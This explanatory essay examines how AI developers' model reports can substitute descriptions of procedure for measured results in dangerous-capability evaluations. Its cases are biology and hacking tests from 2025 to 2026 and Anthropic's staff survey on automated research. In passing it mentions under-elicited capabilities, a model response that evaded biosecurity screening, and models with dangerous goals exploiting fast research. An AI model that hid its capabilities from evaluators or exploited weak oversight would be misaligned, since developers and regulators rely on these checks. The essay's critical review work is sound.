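# How reviewers can tell when descriptions of procedure replace measurement in AI capability evaluations

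## Process evidence, measurement, and how one comes to replace the other

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for abilities that could contribute to serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. This testing is called capability evaluation. The developer then publishes a model report about the testing, which it may call a system card or a model card. Regulators, journalists and outside researchers read model reports to judge whether a release was safe, and most of them have no other information about the tests.

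A model report usually contains capability claims, which are statements that the model can or cannot do something that matters for risk. Some of these claims rest on test results, while others rest on a description of who did the testing, what qualifications they had, and which committee approved the conclusion. Such a description can run to many pages without letting the reader tell whether the claim is true. Aircraft software engineers and financial auditors argued over the same problem long before AI developers encountered it, and they did much of the useful thinking on it.

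### One claim and the evidence for it

Suppose a developer writes that its model gives novices no meaningful help with a dangerous laboratory procedure. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar statement, that a model cannot perform some harmful capability, as its example of a claim. It separates the claim from the evidence (test results and other artefacts that establish facts) and from the argument, which is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

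A measurement is a quantitative result from testing the model, reported with its conditions and uncertainty, that could have contradicted the claim. For task X, the developer could recruit 120 novices, give 60 of them the model and a web browser and the other 60 only the browser, and have graders mark the attempts without knowing who had the model. Suppose 12 people with the model succeed (20%) and 9 without it do (15%), a difference of 5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fits the data, is about −9 to 19 points. A reader can see from these figures that the trial is too small to rule out that the model more than doubles novices' success rate. With 500 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval would shrink to roughly 0 to 10 points.

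Process evidence is information about how the developer ran the evaluation and who took part, such as staff credentials, procedures, sign-offs and policies. For task X, the model report might state that eight members of the testing team had relevant doctorates, that outside specialists reviewed the test plan, that testing lasted six weeks and that an internal safety board approved the conclusion. All of this could be true, and nearly all of it would still be true if the model had tripled the novices' success rate.

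Statisticians express this as the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio near one, such as the eight doctorates, should hardly change anyone's mind. The ratio for the board's approval is harder to judge. The approval carries some information if the board's members saw the trial results and would have refused to sign bad ones. But this is second-hand information about a measurement, and the reader would do better to see the measurement.

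Substitution is the use of process evidence where a claim needs a measurement.

A reviewer judging a measurement will also want to know about its elicitation, baseline, threshold and transcripts. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), repeated attempts and computing time. A model that fails after one careless prompt may succeed after a week of elicitation. A baseline is a score to compare the model's score with, usually from human experts. In the invented trial, the browser-only group provides the baseline. A threshold is the result at which the developer says that a model counts as dangerous or needs stronger safeguards. If the threshold for task X were a rise of ten points in novices' success, the trial with 120 people would not settle whether the model had reached it, but the trial with 1,000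 just about would. A transcript, or log, is the full record of one test run: the instructions, the model's output, its calls to tools and their replies, and the grading.

### What process evidence is good for

Process evidence still has value. In *Software Safety Arguments*, Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, sort evidence by how directly it bears on a safety goal. Direct evidence shows that the software meets the goal; one of their examples is an analysis of the longest time a piece of code can take to run. Backing evidence shows that the direct evidence is sound, for example that the analysis covered the version of the software the customer will receive and that competent people did the work. The researchers say that a safety argument normally needs both kinds, and that direct evidence carries more weight.

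The trial of task X needs backing too. A reader has to know that the developer tested the model it released and not an earlier version, that the graders were blind, and that training the model to refuse dangerous requests did not hide what it can do. Without those assurances, the reader can't tell what the 5 points mean. On the York scheme, the staff's credentials support a measured result, so they have nothing to support when there is no measurement.

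Process evidence can also be used where nobody knows how to measure. *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) starts from a widely accepted limit on what statistical testing and operating experience can demonstrate about software. AI developers also face limits, because no one can ethically let novices finish a weapon, and testing a year-long project takes a year. A developer can honestly describe its precautions if it also states that the measurement is missing and weakens its claim accordingly. It could reasonably write, "We could not test whether the model helps novices with X, and here is what we did instead." It should not present the same precautions as support for the original, confident claim.

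### Why substitution happens without bad faith

Secrecy is part of the reason descriptions of procedure replace measurements. A developer that publishes its test questions on a task may reveal part of how to do the task, and later models may learn the answers. Companies also guard ordinary business information. Weaver and colleagues list the commercial sensitivity of failure data among the reasons it is hard to determine how safe working software is. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, Rushby (2011) similarly complains that aviation companies do not publish their internal data, so outsiders learn something only when a failure causes an incident and investigators write a report. Developers can easily publish a description of procedure because it reveals neither how to do the task nor trade secrets.

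Tests also become saturated, meaning that models score so high on them that they no longer separate the models or rule anything out. The developer still has to write something about task X, and its own staff's judgement is readily available. This is how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, came to rely on a staff survey in 2026.

Cost and deadlines also encourage developers to describe procedure instead of measuring. The trial with 1,000 people needs recruits, laboratory space and months of work, while the list of reviewers and meetings costs nothing extra and is ready on the day of release. Lee and colleagues point out that AI systems keep changing through fine-tuning, retraining and access to new tools, and that these changes invalidate old evidence. By the time the trial ends, the developer may be selling a different model.

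Commercial interest can lead a company to replace measurement with descriptions of procedure through decisions that are each sensible on their own. Dewi Daniels, an engineer at the firm Verocel, retells an older account of Microsoft in *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014). Removing more defects could delay a product and let a competitor take market share, so not aiming for the fewest defects was the right business decision. Daniels adds that makers of safety-critical software should therefore look elsewhere for a model. An AI developer faces a similar trade-off, but also has a reason to prefer descriptions of procedure, because a measurement might cross the threshold and oblige the company to delay the release or pay for safeguards, while a description never will. Over many small choices about which test to fund, this difference favors description over measurement, even if everyone involved means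 well.

Some claims are also worded so that process evidence easily replaces measurement. Weaver and colleagues write that regulators demand such high safety levels of critical software that it is often impossible to assess, before or during operation, whether a product meets them. Developer and assessor then both accept that software made with the recommended techniques is safe enough. The claim of "no meaningful help" has a similar problem. If the developer never attaches a number to "meaningful", no trial result can contradict the claim, and a reviewer can check only whether the testers followed their procedure.

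### The dispute over aircraft software

Safety engineers have argued for decades about whether a good process shows that a product is safe. Much of the argument concerns DO-178B, a set of guidelines from 1992 that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts as one route to approval for aircraft software. It grades software by the harm a failure could do. Developers of Level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, must meet 66 objectives, including reviews, tests and documents; Level B has 65 objectives, Level C 57 and Level D 28. Regulators, however, express the aim as a failure rate of around one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, calls this a conundrum because the objectives concern correctness, and nobody has explained how meeting more of them produces a particular failure rate.

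John McDermid of York doubted that risk varies with the level of rigour. In *Software Safety* (2001), he asked how far one could find evidence that it does, and discussed the advantages of evidence about the product over prescriptions about process. According to Weaver and colleagues, a paper he and D. J. Pumfrey presented at a system-safety conference that year questioned the assumption that software built to stricter levels is less prone to critical failures. One of the few relevant data points comes from the Lockheed C-130J transport aircraft. Andy German, whose study Daniels cites, used static analysis (inspection of code without running it) and found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B software. This is a weak test of whether stricter levels make software safer, because the two levels differ by only one objective on Rushby's count, and an anomaly in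 code need not be a hazard.

The defenders point out that when Daniels wrote in 2014, more than 22,000 certified jet airplanes were in service and nobody had attributed the loss of an aircraft in passenger service to software failure. (The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software played a part, came later.) Rushby thinks the process deserves some of the credit, for several reasons. The industry investigates every accident and writes the lessons into its standards. Passenger aircraft resemble one another and change slowly. Few companies make their systems, and most of those have long experience. Engineers employed by the manufacturers but approved by the FAA review the work at set stages. He also notes that the rival approach, in which the developer writes its own argument for safety, can fail badly, as it did with the Nimrod military aircraft, whose safety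 case an independent review found worthless after a 2006 crash.

Rushby goes on to connect process with failure rates, using an idea from Littlewood and other reliability researchers. Call software perfect if it will never suffer a safety failure, however long it runs. Perfect software contributes nothing to the chance of failure, so:

P(software fails) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(it fails, if imperfect)

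Careful development lowers the first factor, the chance of imperfection, and testing puts an upper limit on the second. Nuclear regulators give no credit for development, so they set the first factor at 1 and typically want tests to show that the second is below one in a thousand. If they accepted that good development brings the first factor below one in ten, tests would only need to show that the second is below one in a hundred. Aircraft certifiers instead set the second factor at 1, so the development process alone must reduce the chance of imperfection to around one in a billion.

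Rushby does not believe that it does. Software has been involved in one accident with serious injuries and in several incidents, after far less than a billion hours of operation, so he suspects a failure rate of about one in ten million per hour, or worse. Manufacturers also do a huge amount of system testing of aircraft, but claim no credit for it under DO-178B. If that testing holds the second factor below one in a thousand, the process may deliver only about one in ten thousand. By these estimates, which he says are rough guesses, three of the seven powers of ten come from uncredited measurement.

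Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway, accept the good record in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* but reject the inference from it. Compliance and safety might both result from something else, such as developers' care. No one has measured the correlation, and a standard that suited older systems may not suit more complex ones. Daniels thinks that DO-178B works very well but agrees that no published data show why. He takes this as a reason for caution, because people who cut objectives to save money might cut one that matters. Both sides think that process has some effect, but neither can say how much. Daniels proposed an experiment in which one team would verify an existing program, such as the encryption library OpenSSL, to Level D, and a second team would take it to Level C and then on to B and A. Comparing the defects found with the effort spent would measure what each level adds.

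In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made sound decisions throughout development, and that successful test flights are only one part of that. They apply the same reasoning to AI, and fault research on AI safety cases for basing release decisions on a failure to find problems in the finished model. This is a fair objection to a model report made up entirely of scores. It is a weaker objection to requiring measurement for a capability claim, which is narrower than a claim that a system is safe to deploy. If developers change a model's training to limit its knowledge of weapons, there is reason to expect that it cannot help with task X, but someone has to test the model to find out whether the changes worked. Feakins and colleagues themselves warn against "paper safety", their term for safety cases that rubber-stamp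 a decision.

AI also lacks most of the supports that Rushby lists for aviation. Models change within months. Aircraft engineers write a specification first, while AI developers discover what a model can do after training it, as Lee and colleagues stress. Even a reader who trusts DO-178B has little reason to extend that trust to an AI developer's review board. DO-178B compliance includes tests and documents that a regulator can inspect, not only credentials and sign-offs.

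### The auditors' rule

Companies that publish accounts also run controls, such as a requirement that two managers approve every large payment. A financial auditor can test whether these controls work or test the figures directly, using what auditors call substantive procedures. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets the standards for audits of listed companies in the United States. Under its *AS 2301* (2010), auditors should carry out substantive procedures for each relevant assertion in every significant account, "regardless of the assessed level of control risk". Good controls reduce how much the auditor must test the figures but never remove the need to test them, partly because managers can override controls and people make mistakes.

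The rule also requires process evidence in some cases. The auditor must test the controls as well when tests of the figures cannot supply enough evidence, for instance because the records exist only in electronic form. The auditor also may not conclude that a control works merely because tests of the figures found no errors.

The PCAOB standard also ranks ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, they are asking the staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking alone is never enough, for controls or for figures. A statement in a model report that experts reviewed the tests is at the bottom of this ranking, because the reader has only the developer's word for it. Auditors also have an agreed framework for what accounts should contain, which reviewers of AI models lack. According to Lee and colleagues,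 organisations that make safety claims about AI do not yet share a vocabulary for them, so a reviewer may have to ask what "meaningful help" means before asking for the figure.

Auditors do not always follow their own rule. *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a statement from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, says PCAOB inspections have repeatedly found auditors who faced a risk of fraud but either did not test the detailed entries or only asked questions.

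## Checking what a report leaves out: three biology and chemistry evaluations from 2025

Model reports had no widely used equivalent of the auditors' framework when McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed one for chemistry and biology in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025). STREAM stands for Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. The eight authors, from research groups such as GovAI, METR and SecureBio, took comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

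Their standard covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. It does not cover trials with human novices, like the invented one on task X, or red-teaming, in which experts probe a model freely for dangerous answers.

### The STREAM checklist

The checklist has 28 criteria in six categories.

| Category | Criteria | What the model report should contain |
|---|---|---|
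| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger that the test bears on, the scores that would show the capability to be present or absent, and a sample item with its answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and type of questions, how the writers made and checked the answer key, and who or what did the grading |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the elicitation techniques |
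| Model performance | 3 | Typical scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Human scores and how the testers got them, or a reason for having none and some other comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and its link to the results, what would have falsified it, expected near-term performance, time allowed for interpretation before release, and disagreements |

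No ordinary test has to meet all 28 criteria. Three of the grading criteria apply when people did the grading, and three others when a model did. Three baseline criteria apply when there is a human baseline, and two others when there isn't. This probably explains why the paper that applied the checklist to real model reports gives the total as 28 in its account of the method and 23 in its results. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but counting only one set of grading criteria and the three criteria for a human baseline gives 23.

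Each criterion has a minimum version, worth half a point, and a fuller version, worth one point. For example, a developer earns half a point on the criterion about interpreting scores if it says whether a score on the test could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability. To earn the full point, it must also give the score ranges, justify them, and say whether it chose them before or after running the test.

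McCaslin and colleagues give sample wording in which a hypothetical developer registers in advance that a score under 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting skill. A score above 60% would be only minor evidence that the model has the skill, because multiple-choice questions are much easier than laboratory work. So a low score on an easy test can support a claim that a model is incapable, but a high score is weak evidence either way, and much of the argument about the 2025 reports depends on this difference.

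Information counts only if it is in the model report itself, even if the paper that introduced the benchmark already includes it. Developers may leave out sensitive details without losing points if they show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish its confirmation.

McCaslin and colleagues say that they grade only reporting, so a report on badly flawed tests could score full marks if it let readers see the flaws. A bigger problem for spotting substitution is that every criterion carries the same weight, and many of them cover process, such as how the testers recruited their human experts. A developer could score fairly well on those criteria without ever saying what results would have changed its conclusions. Reviewers can learn more from which criteria a report misses than from how many.

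### How three reports did

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM checklist to three reports from that year: OpenAI's on o3 (16 April), Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 (22 May) and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro (27 June). All three came out before STREAM, so the developers could not have written their reports to meet it. The reports were among the most detailed at the time. Some other companies had published nothing on their leading models, or too little to grade.

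For most of the tests, two authors graded the report separately, noting the passages they relied on and their reasons. All three authors then met to settle differences, by consensus where possible and by majority vote in a few cases. Because time was short, only one author made the first assessment of the Gemini report, though all three discussed it afterwards. They sent their judgments to each company's safety team, considered the objections, and put the details in files that accompany the paper. All three had helped write the standard they were applying, and they accept that reasonable people could disagree with some of their marks.

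For each of the 23 criteria, Reed and colleagues took the best mark that any of the three reports earned on any test. Counted this way, the reports together met 16 criteria at least partly, including eight fully. Individual tests did worse than this combined count suggests. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on fixing laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for one on long-form biological risk questions. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

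The companies also left out different things. Of the three, only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for its version of SecureBio's virology test, but it left out the human scores that OpenAI and Anthropic included. Reed and colleagues conclude that the companies could improve a good deal just by copying one another.

No report met the other seven criteria, so copying would not have helped with those. The paper names three of them: a sample question, full details of elicitation, and concrete conditions that would have falsified the conclusion. The last is the most directly relevant to whether descriptions of procedure have replaced measurement.

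Reed and colleagues acknowledge why a developer might withhold details. A sample question could reveal something dangerous or leak into the training data of later models, and elicitation details could help attackers or competitors. They suggest blacking out parts of the question and sharing the elicitation details with an outside body. Falsification conditions are harder, because developers often weigh many kinds of evidence together and may have good reasons for not committing to a formula. Anthropic published thresholds for individual benchmarks but not how a set of results would combine to change its verdict, and OpenAI kept its indicative thresholds internal. Reed and colleagues would accept an indicative set of results, published in advance and open to later revision, that would signal more risk than expected. This is a modest request, and the need for holistic judgment isn't much of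 a reason to refuse it.

### Gemini's missing experts

Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests and compared them with those of earlier Gemini models. Readers could see that the new model did somewhat better on each test, but not whether any score was worrying.

Reed and colleagues redrew the chart with human experts' scores added. Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Other researchers had published all the expert scores before the Gemini report appeared, so including them would have taken very little work.

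The comparison is flawed because the experts had to select every correct answer on the virology test, while Gemini had to pick only one, which is much easier. (A later rerun of the harder version also changed the result for o3.) Even so, a score well below the experts' would have been some evidence that Gemini couldn't help someone make a weapon. Scores around or above theirs don't prove that it could, since answering questions about laboratory work is not the same as doing it. But they do mean that the six tests could no longer rule it out, and readers of the original chart couldn't have known this.

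### The 33 questions nobody outside can see

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 includes a private benchmark of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions" from the consultancy Deloitte. The report describes the benchmark as testing knowledge of biological weapons and of "specific steps of the weaponization pathway", but gives no sample question.

Reed and colleagues point out that this leaves open whether the questions ask for facts or for reasoning and planning, whether they have one precise answer or are open-ended, and whether a good answer is a summary or a detailed technical protocol. The same score supports different conclusions depending on the kind of question. If the questions ask for facts that a diligent student could find in a library, a low score would be quite reassuring and a high one would mean little. If they ask the model to plan around obstacles that usually stop experts, a high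 score would be alarming and a low one less reassuring.

One sample question, even a heavily censored one, would narrow this down. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example that blacks out the pathogen, the genes and the protocol but keeps the question's structure, the approximate length of the missing parts and a note that the question is of average difficulty. Readers can tell what kind of task it is without learning how to do it.

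The number of questions, 33, is also informative, and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting it. A model that answered 26 of the 33 correctly would score 79%, but if the questions are treated as a sample from a wider body of knowledge, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 62% to 89%. A test of this size can distinguish a very weak model from a very strong one, but it can't show that a model is just below a threshold.

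### Strong scores and reassuring conclusions

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) argues that better documentation would not have fixed everything. Zach Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, a website on what AI companies do about safety. He posted the piece on 9 June 2025, so he must have read an earlier edition of the Gemini report than the one Reed and colleagues graded. His main complaint is that the companies reported strong results and concluded that their models were not too dangerous, without explaining how they got from the results to that conclusion.

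His clearest example is o3. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices with known biological threats, which means they could not yet do so. It reported four biology tests. OpenAI itself noted that the first was close to saturation, and on the others its models matched or substantially beat the experts. OpenAI didn't say why it concluded that the models could not yet give novices this help, or what scores would have led it to conclude that they could.

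Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model than Opus 4, was below its thresholds of concern, and repeatedly observed that it was less capable than Opus 4. But Anthropic thought Opus 4 might be dangerous, and a less capable model could still be dangerous too.

Stein-Perlman found the same pattern in tests of hacking. For tests on three simulated networks, Anthropic wrote only that Opus 4 "achieved generally higher performance" than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Since Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of the three, the newer model must have done well, yet Anthropic ruled out dangerous ability. He was less critical of Google DeepMind, because its hacking results were low enough to suggest that its conclusion was right, though it also gave no threshold.

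Stein-Perlman also thought that the companies' elicitation was poor, so the true scores were even higher. On part of a benchmark of AI research tasks, Anthropic got 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR, an independent group that tests AI models, had got 0.51 from the same model, though Anthropic said the scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind changed one score from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by recalculating it to allow the model several attempts. Other researchers reran some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman added that Meta was right to conclude that its model did not have dangerous hacking abilities, but Meta's low scores did not support that conclusion.

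Stein-Perlman writes that o3's biology scores "seem to suggest that o3 does have dangerous bio capabilities", but the scores can't show that, for the reason McCaslin and colleagues give in their sample wording. Noosphere89, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, defended the companies' high thresholds on similar grounds, arguing that benchmarks overstate how useful a model is in practice because they don't require long memory or learning on the job. That may well be true, but OpenAI was making the capability claim, so it was OpenAI's job to supply this argument, with some evidence of how much benchmarks overstate usefulness. Stein-Perlman's narrower point, that the reports did not support their conclusions, still holds.

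None of the companies seems to have answered Stein-Perlman in public. His post drew 13 comments on LessWrong, and none is identified as a developer's reply. The closest thing to a reply is the private exchange between the companies' safety teams and Reed's group, which was about how the reports were graded, not whether their conclusions followed. Stein-Perlman doubted that better reports would change much, because he expected the results to have little influence on what companies release.

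### Warning signs

These cases suggest signs that a reviewer should look for. Most can have innocent explanations, so each is a reason to ask a question.

- Credentials without findings. The developer describes who did the testing but not what they found. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), by contrast, a sentence about the virologists who wrote a test comes shortly before the model's score on it.
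- Procedures without results. Google DeepMind mentioned red-teaming of Gemini 2.5 Pro and shared no figures from it. Meta said that it had tested Llama 4 for biological and hacking threats and published no results at all. Long reports do this as well: the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Anthropic's 150-page report on that model still has several tests whose results the company kept to itself.
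- Adjectives for numbers, such as "generally higher performance".
- No sample size or uncertainty. Without the number of questions, a reader can't tell a real difference from noise.
- No baseline, or only an earlier model from the same company. The comparison shows progress and says nothing about danger.
- No result that would have changed the verdict. This is the most serious of the six, and all three reports from 2025 had it.

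A reviewer can apply the signs by going through a passage one sentence at a time and asking whether each sentence would read the same if the result had been the opposite. Here is an invented paragraph about task X, the dangerous laboratory procedure:

> Our biosecurity team includes nine specialists with doctorates in virology, microbiology and chemistry. Over five weeks they tested the model with a wide range of automated and expert-led evaluations. The model improved only modestly on its predecessor. It answered 71% of questions correctly on our internal protocol benchmark. Experts who read its answers found errors that would hinder a novice. We weighed all the evidence and concluded that the model gives novices no meaningful help with task X.

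Suppose that the model had in fact tripled novices' success.

| Sentence | Would it read the same? | What the reviewer should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Nine specialists | Yes | What they found |
| Five weeks of tests | Yes | The list of tests, with a result for each |
| Modest improvement | Quite possibly | The size of the improvement, since a developer could call 4 points modest, or 14 |
| 71% correct | Probably not | The number of questions, the margin of error and the experts' score |
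| Errors that would hinder a novice | Quite possibly | How many errors, how serious, and how many the experts make themselves |
| No meaningful help | No, if the developer is honest | The result that would have led to the other conclusion |

The 71% is the only measured result in the paragraph, and readers can't interpret it without knowing how scientists with doctorates score on the benchmark. It gives some support to the conclusion if those scientists average 90%, but none if they average 50%.

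A reviewer can do this check faster by replacing the last sentence with its opposite, such as "Weighing all the evidence, we are treating the model as dangerous." The other five sentences fit that ending just as well, so they can't have been the reason for the original conclusion.

Suppose the developer had written that the model answered 142 of 200 questions correctly (71%, with a 95% confidence interval of 65% to 77%), that 20 scientists averaged 58%, and that the developer had decided beforehand to treat only a score below 58% as evidence of safety. These details would add one line to the report and show that the benchmark does not support the conclusion.

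The check can fail a useful sentence or pass a bad measurement. The sentence about the nine specialists fails, but it may still belong in the report as support for results given elsewhere, so a reviewer should look through the whole document before objecting. Meta's 5% passes because it was a real measurement, but it would have been different if the testers had drawn out more of the model's ability, and a reviewer could not have known that from the wording.

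### Did the September 2026 reports do better?

OpenAI published its report on GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its biology section clearly improves on the o3 report in one respect, because every test now has a numerical threshold. OpenAI uses four tests to judge whether a model reaches its "High" level, at which the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Astra is trained to refuse some questions, so OpenAI also gives a cautious upper figure that counts refusals as correct.

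| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published protocols, open-ended | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Three of the thresholds are roughly the 80th-percentile scores from groups of 36, 19 and 12 human experts. For the fourth, on the tacit knowledge test, OpenAI scored the experts' most common answer to each question. Astra passed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treats it as High. A reader can check that classification and see that the tacit knowledge result depends entirely on how one counts refusals. Astra scored 45.4% on the published-protocols test, but with 108 questions the margin of error is up to about nine points either way, which is enough to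 reach the threshold.

The reassuring claim that Astra falls short of "Critical" needs the most support. At that level a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process without a person. OpenAI ran four prediction tests, and Astra missed the threshold on all of them. On one, predicting how small changes affect a human protein's function, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI explains that this is relevant because the task is more constrained than designing something new, so a model that does badly on it probably can't do the harder task either. Stein-Perlman could not find this kind of reasoning in 2025.

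The gaps shared by all three earlier reports have only partly closed. OpenAI describes its question types in some detail but prints no sample biology question with its answer. On elicitation, it lists the tools and data for a few tests and otherwise says that it tried "a variety of elicitation methods, including scaffolding and prompting where relevant". It does not say that it fixed the thresholds before testing Astra. It calls the Critical thresholds preliminary, says that some were difficult to set, and expects to change them. It also doesn't say whether a Critical rating would have required crossing one threshold or all four.

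Some evidence has no threshold. SecureBio tested Astra for OpenAI and found that a version without the usual refusals produced the first response SecureBio had seen get full marks on a test of evading screening. SecureBio's experts doubted whether the method was practical. OpenAI reports this finding but does not explain how it affects the verdict, which OpenAI bases on its own four tests.

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic says it treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with new ones. Its reasons are that Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly" from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. These are statements about results, and a much more capable model would have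 made them false, so they are better than most of the invented paragraph. But they use "modestly" in place of a number, and the baseline is the company's own earlier model. A summary can't include everything, but a reviewer checking the verdict needs the scores behind "modestly" and the original evidence of the weaknesses in Mythos 5.1. The reviewer should also check which threshold Anthropic applied, because its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among recent changes to the company's safety policy.

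## Asking for the record behind a summary: Anthropic's staff survey of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do the work of the company's own researchers. Most of the relevant tests were saturated, so it asked 16 employees. None of them believed that Opus 4.6 met the threshold. Anthropic reported this result in one sentence of its Risk Report, which covers the dangers of all its models.

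That sentence gives a sample size and a result, so a reviewer who asked whether it would read the same if the result had been the opposite would have accepted it. METR reviewed this part of the Risk Report with access to the survey questions and to summaries of what happened after staff answered. It found problems that no one could have spotted from the sentence alone.

### The claim, and the tests that ran out

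In the Risk Report, Anthropic considered the danger that AI models might automate research and development. Very fast progress in weapons, energy or AI itself could upset the balance of power between countries, and models with dangerous goals could exploit the new technology. Anthropic judged the risk of such a catastrophe from its models to be "very low", and the only reason it gave was that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough.

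Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and so was still far from automating all of Anthropic's AI research. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields because it knows that field best. The argument depends on the comparison with an entry-level researcher, so a reader would look for a measurement there.

Anthropic did have measurements. In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported these results, among others:

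| Task | Threshold | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software bugs (harder problems only) | 22.5 of 45 | 21.24 |
| Speeding up low-level code | 100× | 190×, or 427× with an experimental harness |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4× | 34× |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 12 | 21.99 |
| Forecasting, hard version (lower is better) | 5.3 | 5.86 |
| Writing a compiler, complex tests | 90% | 65.83% |
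| Scaled-down research projects | 0.60 | 0.61 |

A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and runs it on tasks. The model missed three of these thresholds, two of them narrowly. Anthropic concluded that its automated research tests were no longer useful for ruling out the capability and said it would probably stop using them. Anthropic had said in advance that, on the research projects, only a score below the threshold would be reassuring and a higher one would need closer scrutiny.

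The scrutiny consisted mainly of the staff survey. Anthropic openly acknowledged that the case for ruling out the capability was "more tenuous than for any previous model" and that the margin to the threshold was unclear. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, responded to the use of a staff survey with "Yikes", but thought every other company's system was worse.

The system card also says that Anthropic looked at how its staff used the model and found "a significant number" of real research tasks that Opus 4.6 failed but that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. This bears directly on the claim and could have been better evidence, but Anthropic didn't say how many of these tasks there were or how many tasks the model had attempted.

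### Behind "none of the participants"

The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to its harness and tools. According to Anthropic's system card, 11 people at first thought this unlikely, 3 thought it likely, and 2 thought the model could already do the job. So 5 of the 16 (31%) initially contradicted the claim.

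Anthropic had a reasonable motive for contacting all five, because several had given other answers that didn't fit. For example, some doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help, and some reported that it made them only slightly more productive. According to Anthropic, each of the five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

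METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives a different count. Anthropic had told METR privately that one of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up, explaining that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may well be true, but the response is then a missing answer, and Anthropic had counted it as a no.

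| Account of the 16 answers | Under 50% | 50% or more | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers, in the system card | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| After the follow-ups, in the Risk Report | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| After the follow-ups, according to METR | 15 | 0 | 1 |

Someone who read only the Risk Report would never learn that almost a third of the respondents had first said yes. That omission matters more than the one missing answer out of 16, which hardly affects the total. Part of the record was already public, though. The Risk Report refers readers to the right section of the system card, where a reviewer with no special access could have found the 11, the 3 and the 2.

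The follow-ups were also biased, because contacting only the people who gave alarming answers can reduce the number of those answers but can't increase it. Suppose that one person in five, whatever their first answer, would change it after a conversation. Contacting all 16 people would turn one yes into a no and about two noes into yeses, leaving roughly six yeses. Contacting only the five who said yes would leave four. Anthropic could have avoided this by contacting everyone, or by choosing in advance which inconsistencies would trigger a message and applying that rule to yeses and noes alike.

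METR rated this a minor issue. It worried that staff might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form, but had no reason to think Anthropic had pushed anyone hard. It had seen only summaries of the conversations.

The form's wording also favoured a reassuring answer. Its title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4, or AI Safety Level 4, was the next level of safeguards in Anthropic's safety policy, so staff knew what a yes would imply. Its introduction described the survey as one of the main inputs on "ruling out or in" that level. The most important question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought it plausible that this wording made people somewhat more likely to understate the model's abilities, and again called the problem minor.

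Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of Anthropic's models, while this one deliberately included people from general research channels and infrastructure work. Anthropic explained that heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate, but acknowledged that people with little experience of a model find it hard to judge. In the Risk Report, Anthropic added that staff based their answers partly on using versions earlier than the final one.

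### Sixteen ticks in the same box

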